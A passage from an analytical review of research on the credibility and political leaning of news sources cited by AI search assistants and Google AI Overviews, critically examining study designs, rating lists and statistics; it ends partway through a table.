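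The user's country mattered more than the provider. Answers to users in India had a low-quality share 9.8 percentage points higher than answers to users in the United States. China had the next largest difference, at 3.3 points. This fits the explanation that questions from India bring up Indian news, much of it at indiatimes.com. For Brazil, the high-quality share was 6.9 points lower but the low-quality share was no higher, so unrated outlets made up the difference. Yang concludes that citation patterns come mainly from the AI systems rather than from users' questions. For source quality, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with his figures, since the low-quality share differed by at most about 3 points between providers.

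The regression also reverses the order of Google and Perplexity, so neither ranking of the two is secure. Google does better in the raw shares, but in the regression its high-quality share is 5.0 points below Perplexity's and its low-quality share is 2.3 points above. Yang writes that the regression confirms the raw pattern, which is true of OpenAI's lead but not of the order of Google and Perplexity. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the regression leaves out questions that aren't in English. That would remove many of Perplexity's links to Chinese sites but few of Google's to indiatimes.com, because many Indians ask in English. The regression also counts unrated outlets in the total, and it gives an answer with one news link the same weight as an answer with ten. It explains only 13% of the variation in the high-quality share and 5% in the low-quality share.

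### Left, right and centre

Yang measured political leaning with a different dataset, DomainDemo, which matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registrations. A site scores −1 if only Democrats share it and +1 if only Republicans do. He counted sites below −0.33 as left-leaning and sites above 0.33 as right-leaning.

Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of OpenAI's news citations, 26.3% of Google's and 23.6% of Perplexity's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.2%. Most of the rest went to outlets in the centre, such as Reuters and the BBC. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. Even Perplexity, which had the lowest ratio of left to right, cited left-leaning outlets about 20 times as often as right-leaning ones.

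The scores, though, describe an outlet's American audience rather than its reporting. By this measure, the Russian business site rbc.ru and the Chinese portal sina.com.cn count as left-leaning, presumably because the few Americans who shared them were mostly Democrats. The study also doesn't measure how much news right-leaning outlets had published on these questions, so it cannot show how far the models passed over suitable articles.

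### Whether users preferred better sources

Yang next tested whether people preferred answers with better-rated sources. He took the 1,534 conversations in which both answers cited a news outlet and the visitor picked a winner. He analysed them with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and predicts the vote from the difference between the two:

**Probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

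The score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as its length, its number of citations and the share of its news links that go to low-quality outlets. If people had marked answers down for poor sources, that share would have had a clearly negative weight. Yang found that longer answers won more often, but found no significant effect of source quality, political leaning or the proportion of news among the links.

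That is weaker evidence of indifference than it may seem. Fewer than a tenth of the rated news citations went to low-quality outlets, so many of the 1,534 pairs must have had no such citation in either answer, and we can't learn from those pairs how people react to poor sources. A modest dislike of them could easily have gone undetected.

Miroyan and colleagues analysed more votes, 12,652 in all, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. A standardised increase in the number of supported claims was associated with about 33% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in claims with irrelevant citations was associated with about 31% higher odds. Contradictory citations had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, and answers with many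 citations may have been better in other ways.

In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants generally found sources useful, and some considered them crucial, but they also complained that checking them takes considerable effort. *Who says that’s true?*, Technion university's summary of a study of chatbot users, reports that they often settled for a familiar website name and that almost nobody asked the bot why it had chosen its sources. People may therefore want reliable sources but still vote without looking at them.

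### An experiment on links and trust

An experiment is more informative than votes, which cannot separate the effect of links from the effect of everything else in an answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with links and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness.

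Links raised average trust by 0.09 points, a small but statistically significant increase. Within the group that saw links, the researchers replaced one good link with a bad one in some answers. This lowered trust by an average of 0.02 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Li and Aral's experiment supports the claim that links increase trust even when one of them is bad. This is narrower than the usual summary, that links increase trust even if they are invalid, because each altered answer had only one bad link, usually a broken one, and the rest still worked. Only two of the questions used a link to a real but irrelevant page. For those, the margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12, so an irrelevant link might have cancelled the whole benefit of having links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), even random citations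 raised trust, which provides some support for the broader claim. Li and Aral did not vary the reputation of the publishers, so their result does not show whether people would trust an answer less if it cited a site with a very low NewsGuard score.

### Training on what users prefer

Developers often train chatbots on votes like these. They first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will choose, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to build reward models, possibly alongside objective measures of quality.

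A reward model trained only on these votes would give higher scores to long answers with many links. It would score an answer little higher for a link that supports the claim than for one that doesn't, and it would learn almost nothing about publishers. A chatbot trained this way could still cite good outlets, but only because its search engine ranked them highly or its developers added a separate rule.

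Training on the votes might also lead the chatbot to cite rated publishers less often. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better with voters, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. If training replaced newspaper links with links to Reddit threads, the share of rated news citations that are low-credibility might not change, because the calculation would leave out the threads. This is only a possible risk, since neither Yang nor Miroyan and colleagues show that any of the three companies trained its search models on such votes.

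### Newer data from real users

The 12 models belonged to the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Sonar families, and newer models have replaced them. Yang's percentages therefore describe spring 2025 and may not apply to today's products.

A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots searched the web for 48,703 answers in these conversations. Unlike the visitors to Search Arena, these people were using the chatbots for their own purposes. Most of the ChatGPT conversations were reused from *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and covers December 2022 to January 2026.

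The chatbots received search results from very different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in Claude's. The Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results and 32.3% of Grok's. DeepSeek cited 34.1% of the results it received, Claude 19.9%, ChatGPT 13.3% and Grok 1.8%.

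Amani and colleagues also found that the cited pages came from higher-ranked domains than the search results as a whole, and they describe these domains as more authoritative. But they used the Tranco ranking, which measures popularity, and a popular site can be unreliable. They did not apply publisher ratings, so their study has no quality figure to compare with Yang's. A figure based on NewsGuard scores would leave out much of what ChatGPT and Grok retrieve, such as Reddit threads.

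## What chat assistants cite when asked about disputed claims

Most of the people described in the last section asked chatbots about topics like software and markets, which seldom lead to a propaganda site. To learn how chatbots choose sources when many bad ones are available, researchers have to ask about claims that unreliable sites promote. Vykopal and colleagues did this in the second half of 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

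### A hundred claims and six prompts

The researchers took their 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine, and local matters in countries including Malta and Nigeria. One claim was that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA, and another was that Ukraine's army sells American weapons to Mexican cartels. For the war, they chose only claims from Russian disinformation campaigns. They reworded every claim so that a search would not lead straight back to the fact-checker's article. This mostly worked, since the four assistants cited those articles only 13 times in total.

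The researchers put each claim into six prompts, which made 600 conversations per assistant. Three prompts were written as if by someone checking the claim and three as if by someone who believed it. A believer might write that "certain discoveries" had shown the claim to be true and ask for more details. But one of the fact-checker's prompts, "Given that [claim], can you explain this by providing evidence?", was also worded as if the claim were true.

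MBFC ratings were available for about 8,000 domains. The researchers sorted many of the unrated sites themselves and put those they recognised as disinformation in the low-credibility group. They also added fact-checking organisations from a list kept by Duke University. They report excluding any site that still had no rating.

Sorting the sites took judgement. Government sites count as credible, but the site of Russia's foreign ministry, mid.ru, is in the low-credibility group. It was one of the most cited sites in that group, with 33 citations from three of the assistants. Some of those citations may have been reasonable, because an answer that debunks a Russian claim might link to the ministry to show that Russia made it. The low-credibility rate counts such a link the same as one in an answer that presents the ministry's claim as fact.

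### Few bad sources, but many middling ones

The first three columns of figures are shares of classified citations, averaged over conversations, so a conversation with three links counts as much as one with thirty.

| Assistant | Credible | Low-credibility | Neither | Links per conversation | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.27% | 22.6% | 14 | 14% |
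| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.03% | 26.6% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.69% | 13.0% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.07% | 18.9% | 8 | 4% |

GPT-5 has the lowest share of citations to credible sites, but only about 2% of its citations went to low-credibility sites. More than a quarter fall into neither group. Some of these went to Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, which count as mixed and are all among its ten most cited sites. Social media made up only 4.3% of GPT-5's citations, though, so most of the citations in neither group must have gone to other kinds of sites.

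The total used to calculate the credible and low-credibility shares may include unrated sites. According to the paper's main text, the calculation leaves them out, but the formula in its appendix gives them a score of zero, the same as mixed sites. Suppose an assistant gives 100 links, of which 70 are credible, 8 mixed, 2 low-credibility and 20 unrated. If the total includes the unrated links, the credible share is 70% and the low-credibility share is 2%. Without them, the shares are 87.5% and 2.5%. GPT-5's credible share could therefore be low because it cited more mixed sources, or partly because it cited more unrated sites.

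The choice of claims also helped the assistants. Fact-checkers had already examined every claim, so the web contained at least one good page about each. Fact-checking sites received 35% of Perplexity's citations, 27% of GPT-4o's, 24% of GPT-5's and 16% of Qwen's. New rumours would have no such page, so the rates for them could well be higher.

### Russian sites and climate sceptics

The war in Ukraine accounted for 129 of the 337 citations to disinformation sites, more than any other topic. About three-quarters of these were to Russian propaganda outlets. Besides the foreign ministry, the assistants often cited the newspaper Izvestia and the news site EurAsia Daily. GPT-4o also cited news-pravda.com, part of a network that republishes Russian state propaganda, eight times.

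| Low-credibility rate, of classified citations | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.26% | 0.88% | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Climate change | 2.95% | 3.44% | 1.18% | 0.86% |
| US politics | 1.31% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Local | 1.28% | 2.43% | 0.10% | 2.50% |
| War in Ukraine | 4.55% | 2.63% | 1.52% | 1.92% |

The war was the worst topic for GPT-4o and Perplexity, while GPT-5 did worse on climate change and Qwen on local claims. These differences are uncertain because each topic has only 20 claims, and the six conversations about a claim are likely to bring up many of the same pages. One or two claims that lead to several bad sites can change a topic's rate, so the published margins of error (1.9 points either way for GPT-4o on the war) are probably too small.

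### One link in fifty, one conversation in seven

A low-credibility rate of about 2% sounds reassuring, but with 20 links in the average conversation, 15% of GPT-5's conversations contained a disinformation source. If every link had the same chance p of being bad, independently of the others, then in a conversation with n links

**Chance of at least one bad link = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

For GPT-5, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.0203)²⁰, or 34%.

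| Assistant | Conversations with a bad link, by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8% | 4% |

The observed shares for three of the assistants are about half what the formula predicts. One likely reason is that bad links tend to appear together. If Russian sites dominate the search results for a claim, an answer may cite several of them, while an answer about flu shots cites none. The formula also applies the rate to every link, although the researchers calculated that rate from classified links only.

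The four assistants together gave 337 bad citations, which are 1.2% of all 28,698 citations, including unrated ones, but appear in roughly 9% of the conversations. The gap between two assistants also depends on the measure. GPT-5's rate is three times Perplexity's per citation and more than four times Perplexity's per conversation, because GPT-5 gives over three times as many links. A developer could lower the rate per conversation by showing fewer links, without choosing better sources.

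### How much of an answer depends on a bad source

A link to a non-credible source matters less if it is the eighteenth of twenty and supports only a minor detail. Vykopal and colleagues calculated separate groundedness scores for credible and non-credible sources, which show how much the answers depended on the non-credible ones.

| Share of factual statements supported by | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
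|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| A credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |
| A non-credible source | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Qwen rarely cited non-credible sources, but relied on them heavily when it did. The researchers report that when a Qwen answer cited at least one, such sources supported around 60% of its factual statements. Their averages imply a lower share, about 25%, if 4% of conversations contained a non-credible source and 1.0% of all statements rested on one. The same calculation gives roughly 10% for GPT-5. Qwen's share is higher either way, probably because its answers are short. They average 124 words and 8 links, compared with 466 words and 20 links for GPT-5, so each source supports more of the answer.

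Gaps in the ratings can also affect this measure, as local claims show. Cited pages supported 82.7% of GPT-5's statements about local claims, but credible pages supported only 63.9%. Mixed or unrated sources must have supported most of the difference. These could be gossip sites or good newspapers in countries where MBFC rates few outlets, and the figures don't distinguish between them.

Differences of a few points in these results mean little. For Qwen's answers on health, the share of statements supported by credible sources (80.8%) is higher than the share supported by any source (77.3%), which is logically impossible. The language model judging the statements assessed each group of sources separately and evidently sometimes accepted a statement in one run but rejected it in another.

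### Does it matter what the user believes?

The study provides weak evidence that someone who already believes a false claim receives worse sources than a sceptic. This might happen because the assistant searches for what the user seems to want.

| Low-credibility rate, of classified citations | Fact-checker | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.81% | 2.73% |
| GPT-5 | 1.87% | 2.20% |
| Perplexity | 0.76% | 0.63% |
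| Qwen Chat | 1.03% | 1.10% |

Only GPT-4o shows a sizeable gap, 0.9 points. Combining its two published margins of error gives a margin of about 1.1 points for the gap, so the true gap could be zero. Vykopal and colleagues describe the effect of the user's stance on credibility as small but significant. Their table of significance tests doesn't help settle this, because the row for the user's stance repeats numbers from the rows that compare assistants, apparently by mistake.

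The design may also make a real effect look smaller than it is, because one of the fact-checker's three prompts sounds like a believer's and some of the claims are true, such as that Kamala Harris was an original backer of the Green New Deal. There is no particular reason to expect bad sources for someone who believes a true claim.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a larger difference using more extreme questions. The test put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. A third of the questions were neutral, a third assumed a pro-Russian view, and a third demanded material to support one. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to the neutral questions, 18% of answers to those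 that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% of answers to the demands. ChatGPT cited nearly three times as many of these sources for the demands as for the neutral questions, while Grok cited about the same number for all three types. Gemini cited very few and sometimes refused to answer. Only two links led to the Pravda network, the group of sites that includes news-pravda.com.

These figures can't be compared with the 2% above because they are shares of answers and count outlets tied to the Russian state, not sites with low ratings. The questions also differed in subject as well as stance. The neutral question about refugees was how European states support them, and the most extreme was a request for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A search for terrorist plots will bring up different pages whatever the user believes. The results show that loaded questions bring up propaganda,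 but they are weaker evidence that an assistant gives a believer different sources from a sceptic who asks about the same claim.

The user's belief may affect the answer more than the list of sources does. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with artificial document collections in which equal sets supported a wrong answer and a correct one. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points when the wrong belief was stated before the search, though the effect varied widely between models. Stating the correct belief generally raised accuracy. When models were told to look for contrary evidence, opening more of it did not necessarily improve their answers. A model can therefore read good sources and still agree with a mistaken user, which a publisher rating would not detect.

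### GPT-5 with and without thinking

GPT-5 has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons longer before answering. The system turned this mode on by itself in 58 of the 600 test conversations. In those 58, low-credibility sources made up 0.40% of classified citations, compared with 2.21% in the other 542. The credible share was 85.8%, compared with 69.8%.

The difference is large and has the same direction in all five topics, so a different mix of topics cannot be the only cause. But the researchers did not choose which conversations used thinking. If GPT-5 used thinking more often for claims that happened to have better coverage, its sources would look better even if thinking had no effect on how it picked them. Sending the same 600 prompts in both modes would settle the question. The paper suggests that reasoning can reduce the risk of retrieving bad sources, which is plausible, but this comparison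 does not prove it.

### Reliable sources and wrong verdicts

Neither source ratings nor groundedness shows whether an assistant reached the right conclusion about a claim. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 models 6,137 statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had examined between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to pick one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it didn't have enough information.

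Four of the set-ups used web search, two from OpenAI and two from Google. Google's models gave almost no links. One gave 14 across more than 6,000 answers, and the other gave none. The prompt may partly explain this, because it restricted them to a verdict and a justification in a strict format. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which instructed models to give sources, the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged four links per response.

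The source ratings therefore cover only OpenAI's two search models. DeVerna and colleagues scored the cited sites with NewsGuard's March 2025 snapshot. According to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, nearly 99% of rated citations were to "generally credible" sites, meaning those with a score of 75 or more. The researchers counted only sites that also had a score for political leaning. They don't report what share of citations had ratings, so the share of all citations that went to reliable publishers is unknown.

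PolitiFact was the most cited source and has a perfect NewsGuard score, which raises the result. The sources still looked reliable when the researchers removed PolitiFact, and also when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with PC1. Vykopal and colleagues counted social media as mixed sources, while links to social media drop out of the 99% figure because NewsGuard doesn't score those platforms. The 99% therefore doesn't mean that these models chose better sources than the assistants in the Vykopal study, whose credible shares ranged from 71% to 86%.

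| Model | Correct verdicts | Answers with any link | Answers with a link to the matching fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 27% | – | – |
| GPT-4o Search | 77% | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini, no search | 27% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 61% | 63% | 44% |

More than a third of the answers had no link, so measures based on citations cannot assess them. Of GPT-4o Search's answers that had a link, 72% linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in question.

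DeVerna and colleagues did not test whether answers with better-rated sources were more often correct. There was hardly any variation to test, because 99% of rated citations were in the top group. The two models had the same ten most-cited sources and found the matching fact check about equally often, but GPT-4o Search was right 77% of the time and the other model 61%. The reliability of the publishers can't explain much of that gap. A larger model may be better at using the same pages, or it may use pages that it doesn't cite. GPT-4o Search linked to the matching article for only 46% of the claims, so it must have been right without linking to it for at least 31%.

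"Correct" here means an exact match with PolitiFact. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets no more credit than one that answers "True", so a verdict can be scored as wrong even when the model rightly labeled the claim false.

### What happens when the model gets the fact checks

The researchers also tried giving the models good evidence directly. They built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a program found the six most similar summaries and added them to the prompt. The right summary was among the six 98% of the time.

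| Model | Correct verdicts without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no search | 27% | 86% |
| GPT-4o Search | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, no search | 27% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 61% | 84% |

The study's main result is an average improvement of 233% in macro F1. For each verdict, F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is how often the model was correct when it gave that verdict, and recall is the share of claims with that verdict that the model identified.

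**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. The 233% gain is large partly because most models started very low. GPT-4o without search rose from 0.26 to 0.90 (241%), while GPT-4o Search, which started at 0.76, rose to 0.92 (21%).

A more serious problem with reading this as evidence that good sources produce good answers is that each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the answer key. A model could score well by finding the right summary and copying its last few words. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning. The experiment shows that access helps enormously when someone has already worked out the answer. Testing the models on summaries without verdicts would have shown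 how well they reason from good evidence, and testing them on claims missing from the database would have shown how they perform when no fact-checker has already assessed the claim.

### Newer evidence

Vykopal et al. and DeVerna et al. both presented their papers at conferences in 2026, but they tested models from 2025 or earlier. No one seems to have directly replicated either study on newer models.

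The nearest follow-up, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different question and uses no publisher list. The researchers gave ten search models 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to programming. They rated each source by whether its type suited the subject, so a personal blog could be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the sources and judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

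Of 761,495 citations, 27.1% were to unsuitable types of source and 30.6% misrepresented the cited page. For the worst model, up to 96% of answers contained at least one misleading citation according to the paper's abstract, or 90% according to its introduction. The difference between about 30% of citations and at least 90% of answers has the same cause as the difference between 2% and 15% above.

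Seo and colleagues found that only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations went to unsuitable sources and 41.8% went to official institutions, although it had the lowest share of credible sources among the four assistants that Vykopal and colleagues tested. Its groundedness looks much worse in Seo and colleagues' study, where 42.3% of citations misrepresented the page, while Vykopal and colleagues found support for 84.5% of its statements. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the product, and they counted support differently. If a sentence has three links and only one page supports it, Vykopal and colleagues count one supported statement, but Seo and colleagues count two failed citations.

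## Google AI Overviews: two studies with opposite results

Google's AI Overviews appear on the same page as ordinary search results for the same query, so researchers can compare the reliability of the publishers in each, as well as measure how often Overviews cite unreliable ones. Two large studies made this comparison in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews cite significantly more low-credibility sources than ordinary results do, while Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cite more credible sources.

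### The two designs

Aral and colleagues sampled 11,372 English queries from nine public datasets. About 89% came from three collections released by Google, Microsoft and the question-and-answer site Quora. They ran the queries through SerpApi, a commercial service that returns Google's results as data. The first round, in autumn 2024, covered the seven countries that then had Overviews. A second round covered the same countries in August and September 2025, and a third added 236 more that October and November.

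For each combination of country and query that returned both an Overview and ordinary results, the study looked up the linked sites in MBFC and calculated the share with each credibility rating. It merged the medium and low tiers into a "low credibility" group.

Xu and colleagues collected the searches trending in the United States each day for 40 days, in 19 subject categories. An automated Chrome browser in Virginia entered them into Google. Of the 55,393 searches, 7,583 produced an Overview. The researchers then looked up PC1 scores for the sites in the Overviews and in the rest of the first page.

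| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 11,372 from standard datasets | 55,393 trending searches |
| Place | 243 countries | United States |
| Dates | October 2024 to November 2025 | March and April 2026 |
| Ratings | MBFC credibility tiers | PC1 scores from 0 to 1 |
| Rating coverage, Overviews | 18.7% | 60.4% |
| Rating coverage, ordinary results | 20.8% | 48.6% |
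| Result | Overviews cite more low-credibility sites | Overviews average 0.732, first page 0.611 |

Aral and colleagues show the first study's gap only in a chart and don't print the shares, so its size is hard to tell. They collected 2.8 million search results, and with that much data even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. They tested whether some of their other findings held up under different methods, but they didn't do this for the gap.

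### Does the choice of list explain it?

Xu and colleagues argue that broad tiers such as MBFC's hide differences between sites in the same tier, which a continuous score like PC1 can pick up. To test how much the list matters, they used both lists to score the links that both cover. Overviews scored higher by 0.133 on PC1 and by 0.106 on MBFC, so the choice between these two lists can't fully explain the studies' opposite results.

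The test is weaker than it looks. PC1 is partly based on MBFC's ratings, so the two were likely to agree. Xu and colleagues also used MBFC's factual-reporting rating, whereas Aral and colleagues used its credibility rating, in which sites lose points for political bias and low traffic. An accurate but strongly partisan site with few readers can therefore fall in the medium tier, which the first study counted as "low credibility".

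The merged group may consist mostly of medium-credibility sites, as it did in a third study. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sites with medium or low credibility made up 11.4% of the Overviews' sources and 10.6% of the ordinary results. Low-credibility sites alone made up 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively. (MBFC rated about half of the sources, and the researchers don't say whether the percentages leave out the other half.) If Aral and colleagues' data have a similar split, their result mostly means that Overviews cite more medium-credibility sites, not more low-credibility ones.

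### Does unequal coverage explain it?

In the first study, MBFC had ratings for 18.7% of the links in Overviews and 20.8% of the links in ordinary results. Because of this difference, which group looks worse can depend on whether low-credibility links are counted as a share of rated links or of all links. Suppose, hypothetically, that 11% of the rated Overview links and 10% of the rated ordinary links went to low-credibility sites. Overviews would look worse by that measure. As a share of all links, the figures would be 2.06% for Overviews (0.187 × 11%) and 2.08% for ordinary results (0.208 × 10%), so Overviews would look very slightly better.

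The second study's result is harder to undo. The average for all links depends on what the unscored sites would have scored:

**Average for all links = coverage × average of scored links + (1 − coverage) × average of unscored links**

If the unscored sites averaged 0.5 in both groups, the full averages would be 0.640 for Overviews and 0.554 for the first page. The gap would shrink from 0.121 to 0.086, but Overviews would still average higher. For the first page to match Overviews, its unscored sites would have to average about 0.67 while those in Overviews still averaged 0.5. This is unlikely, because social platforms make up much of the unscored part of the first page.

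### Queries, countries and dates

Sport accounted for 51% of the searches Xu and colleagues ran, and entertainment for 15%. Only 13.7% of their searches produced an Overview, compared with 67% of the American queries Aral and colleagues ran in 2025. Google says it shows Overviews when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and that they may not appear for breaking stories. The trending searches that did produce an Overview may therefore be those with plenty of good pages to cite.

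The mix of subjects alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In an earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, Overviews were significantly ahead in 14 of the 19 categories, including health, science and politics, and significantly behind in none. But a health question trending this week may have very different results from one in a standard dataset, and nobody has run both sets of queries under the same conditions.

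Geography could matter too, because Aral and colleagues averaged over combinations of country and query, and the United States is only one of more than 200 countries in their result. They also used English queries everywhere, including in countries where most people search in another language. But Grossman and colleagues, who collected their data in the United States in December 2025, also found slightly worse MBFC ratings for Overviews. Their gap of 0.8 percentage points comes from one narrow type of question, and they don't report a significance test for it, so it is only weak evidence that Aral and colleagues' result would hold for the United States alone.

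Google may also have improved Overviews between November 2025 and March 2026. Aral and colleagues repeated their queries a year apart, but they don't break down their credibility comparison by year, so it can't show such a trend. The links also change quickly. In Xu and colleagues' data, when the same search produced an Overview on two different days, on average only about 16% of the distinct links appeared both times, though the average quality of the links could have stayed the same.

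Newer evidence doesn't suggest that the sources cited in Overviews have steadily improved relative to ordinary search results. In September 2026, for *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 questions to Google, taken from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI released for testing AI. They scored each page on six criteria rather than using a publisher list. The criteria included whether the page disclosed conflicts of interest, gave dates and came from a qualified author or institution. The pages cited in Overviews scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four criteria and about the same on the other two. Overviews relied more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government services such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

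These differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. The largest was on a criterion that government bodies and major academic hospitals pass automatically, and ordinary search ranks their sites highly for health questions.

### What counts as the first page

Agnoli and colleagues contrast their result with the finding that Overviews cite more credible sites than the first page. The two results are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Agnoli and colleagues compared Overviews with only the top five results. Xu and colleagues also compared Overviews with the top of the page and found a difference in the same direction. For each search, they subtracted the average PC1 score of the first one, three, five or ten links below the Overview from the average score of the Overview's own links.

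| First-page links included | Overviews | First page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 | +0.034 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 | +0.110 |

(The Overview averages vary because each row includes only searches with scored links on both sides.)

They also tried counting every link but giving less weight to those further down:

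**Weight of the link in position r = (1 − ρ) × ρ^(r − 1)**

With ρ = 0.5, the top link gets about half of the weight and the second a quarter, and Overviews trail by 0.016. With ρ = 0.8, the weights fall off more slowly, the top link gets about a fifth, and Overviews lead by 0.021. Only the comparison with the full page gives a difference that is large relative to the usual variation between searches. Xu and colleagues conclude that Overviews are "not consistently more credible" than first-page results, which is more cautious than their abstract.

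The researchers counted 241,710 first-page links for roughly 7,560 searches, or about 32 per search. Grossman and colleagues found an average of only 8.75 ordinary results, and *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports a near-constant 9 or 10. The other links presumably come from the panels of videos, social media posts and news stories that Google places around the main results. Aral and colleagues describe the first page as a list of results with text snippets, which suggests they counted only the usual ten or so. If so, "ordinary results" means different things in the two studies.

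Even within the second study, the choice of first-page links makes a large difference. The earlier version of the paper counted 308,407 of these links, with an average PC1 score of 0.645, while the final version uses a cleaned set of 241,710. Overviews averaged 0.732 in both versions, so the change in first-page links increased their lead by about 40%, from 0.087 to 0.121.

The best comparison depends on what people look at. Agnoli and colleagues chose five results because earlier research suggests that users read down to around the fifth. A link in thirtieth place has little effect on what most people learn. An Overview's hidden sources also have little effect, because Google displays only three until the user clicks for more. The fairest test of what readers see might compare those three with the top three ordinary results, but neither of the two large studies did this.

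Page length doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Overviews still score 0.034 higher when the comparison stops at ten links, which is probably close to the number Aral and colleagues used.

### Social platforms with publisher scores

Social platforms supply 49.9% of the first-page links in the study by Xu and colleagues but only 14.2% of the links in Overviews. The researchers count 11 such platforms, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where users post material without strong editorial control. Links without a PC1 score are excluded from the comparison, but every ordinary link to facebook.com is scored 0.407, well below the average for either group. A page with many Facebook links therefore gets a low average even if all the publishers on it are excellent.

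The checks against other lists point to the same problem. Each row of this table includes only the links that both PC1 and one other measure cover.

| Other measure | Overview lead on PC1 | Overview lead on the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC factual reporting | +0.133 | +0.106 |
| Lasser and colleagues' list | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Scores based on links between news sites | +0.005 | −0.007 (not significant) |

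All three rows use the same PC1 scores, but the lead falls from 0.133 to almost nothing when the comparison is limited to sites on the list that Lasser and colleagues compiled. The drop can only come from a change in which links are included. First-page links have an average PC1 score of 0.608 among those MBFC covers and 0.827 among those on the Lasser list, so the Lasser list must omit most of the low-scoring sites. Social platforms are the most likely omissions, since they supply half of all first-page links.

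The published totals allow a rough estimate of how much of the lead comes from social platforms:

1. Overviews had 8,671 links to social platforms and 52,375 to other sites. Of all these links, 36,895 had a PC1 score.
2. The first page had 120,695 links to social platforms and 121,015 to other sites. About 117,500 of these had a score.
3. Assume that PC1 covers the same share of social links in both groups, and the same share of other links. The only shares that fit both totals are 32% of social links and 65% of other links.
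4. Social platforms then make up about 33% of the scored links on the first page but only 7.5% of those in Overviews.
5. If they all score 0.407, like Facebook, the other sites average about 0.76 in Overviews and 0.71 on the first page.

Leaving out social platforms would cut the lead from 0.12 to about 0.05. Giving every social link a score of 0.407, including those that PC1 doesn't cover, would raise the lead to about 0.16.

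| Treatment of social platforms | Overviews | First page | Overview lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out (estimate) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
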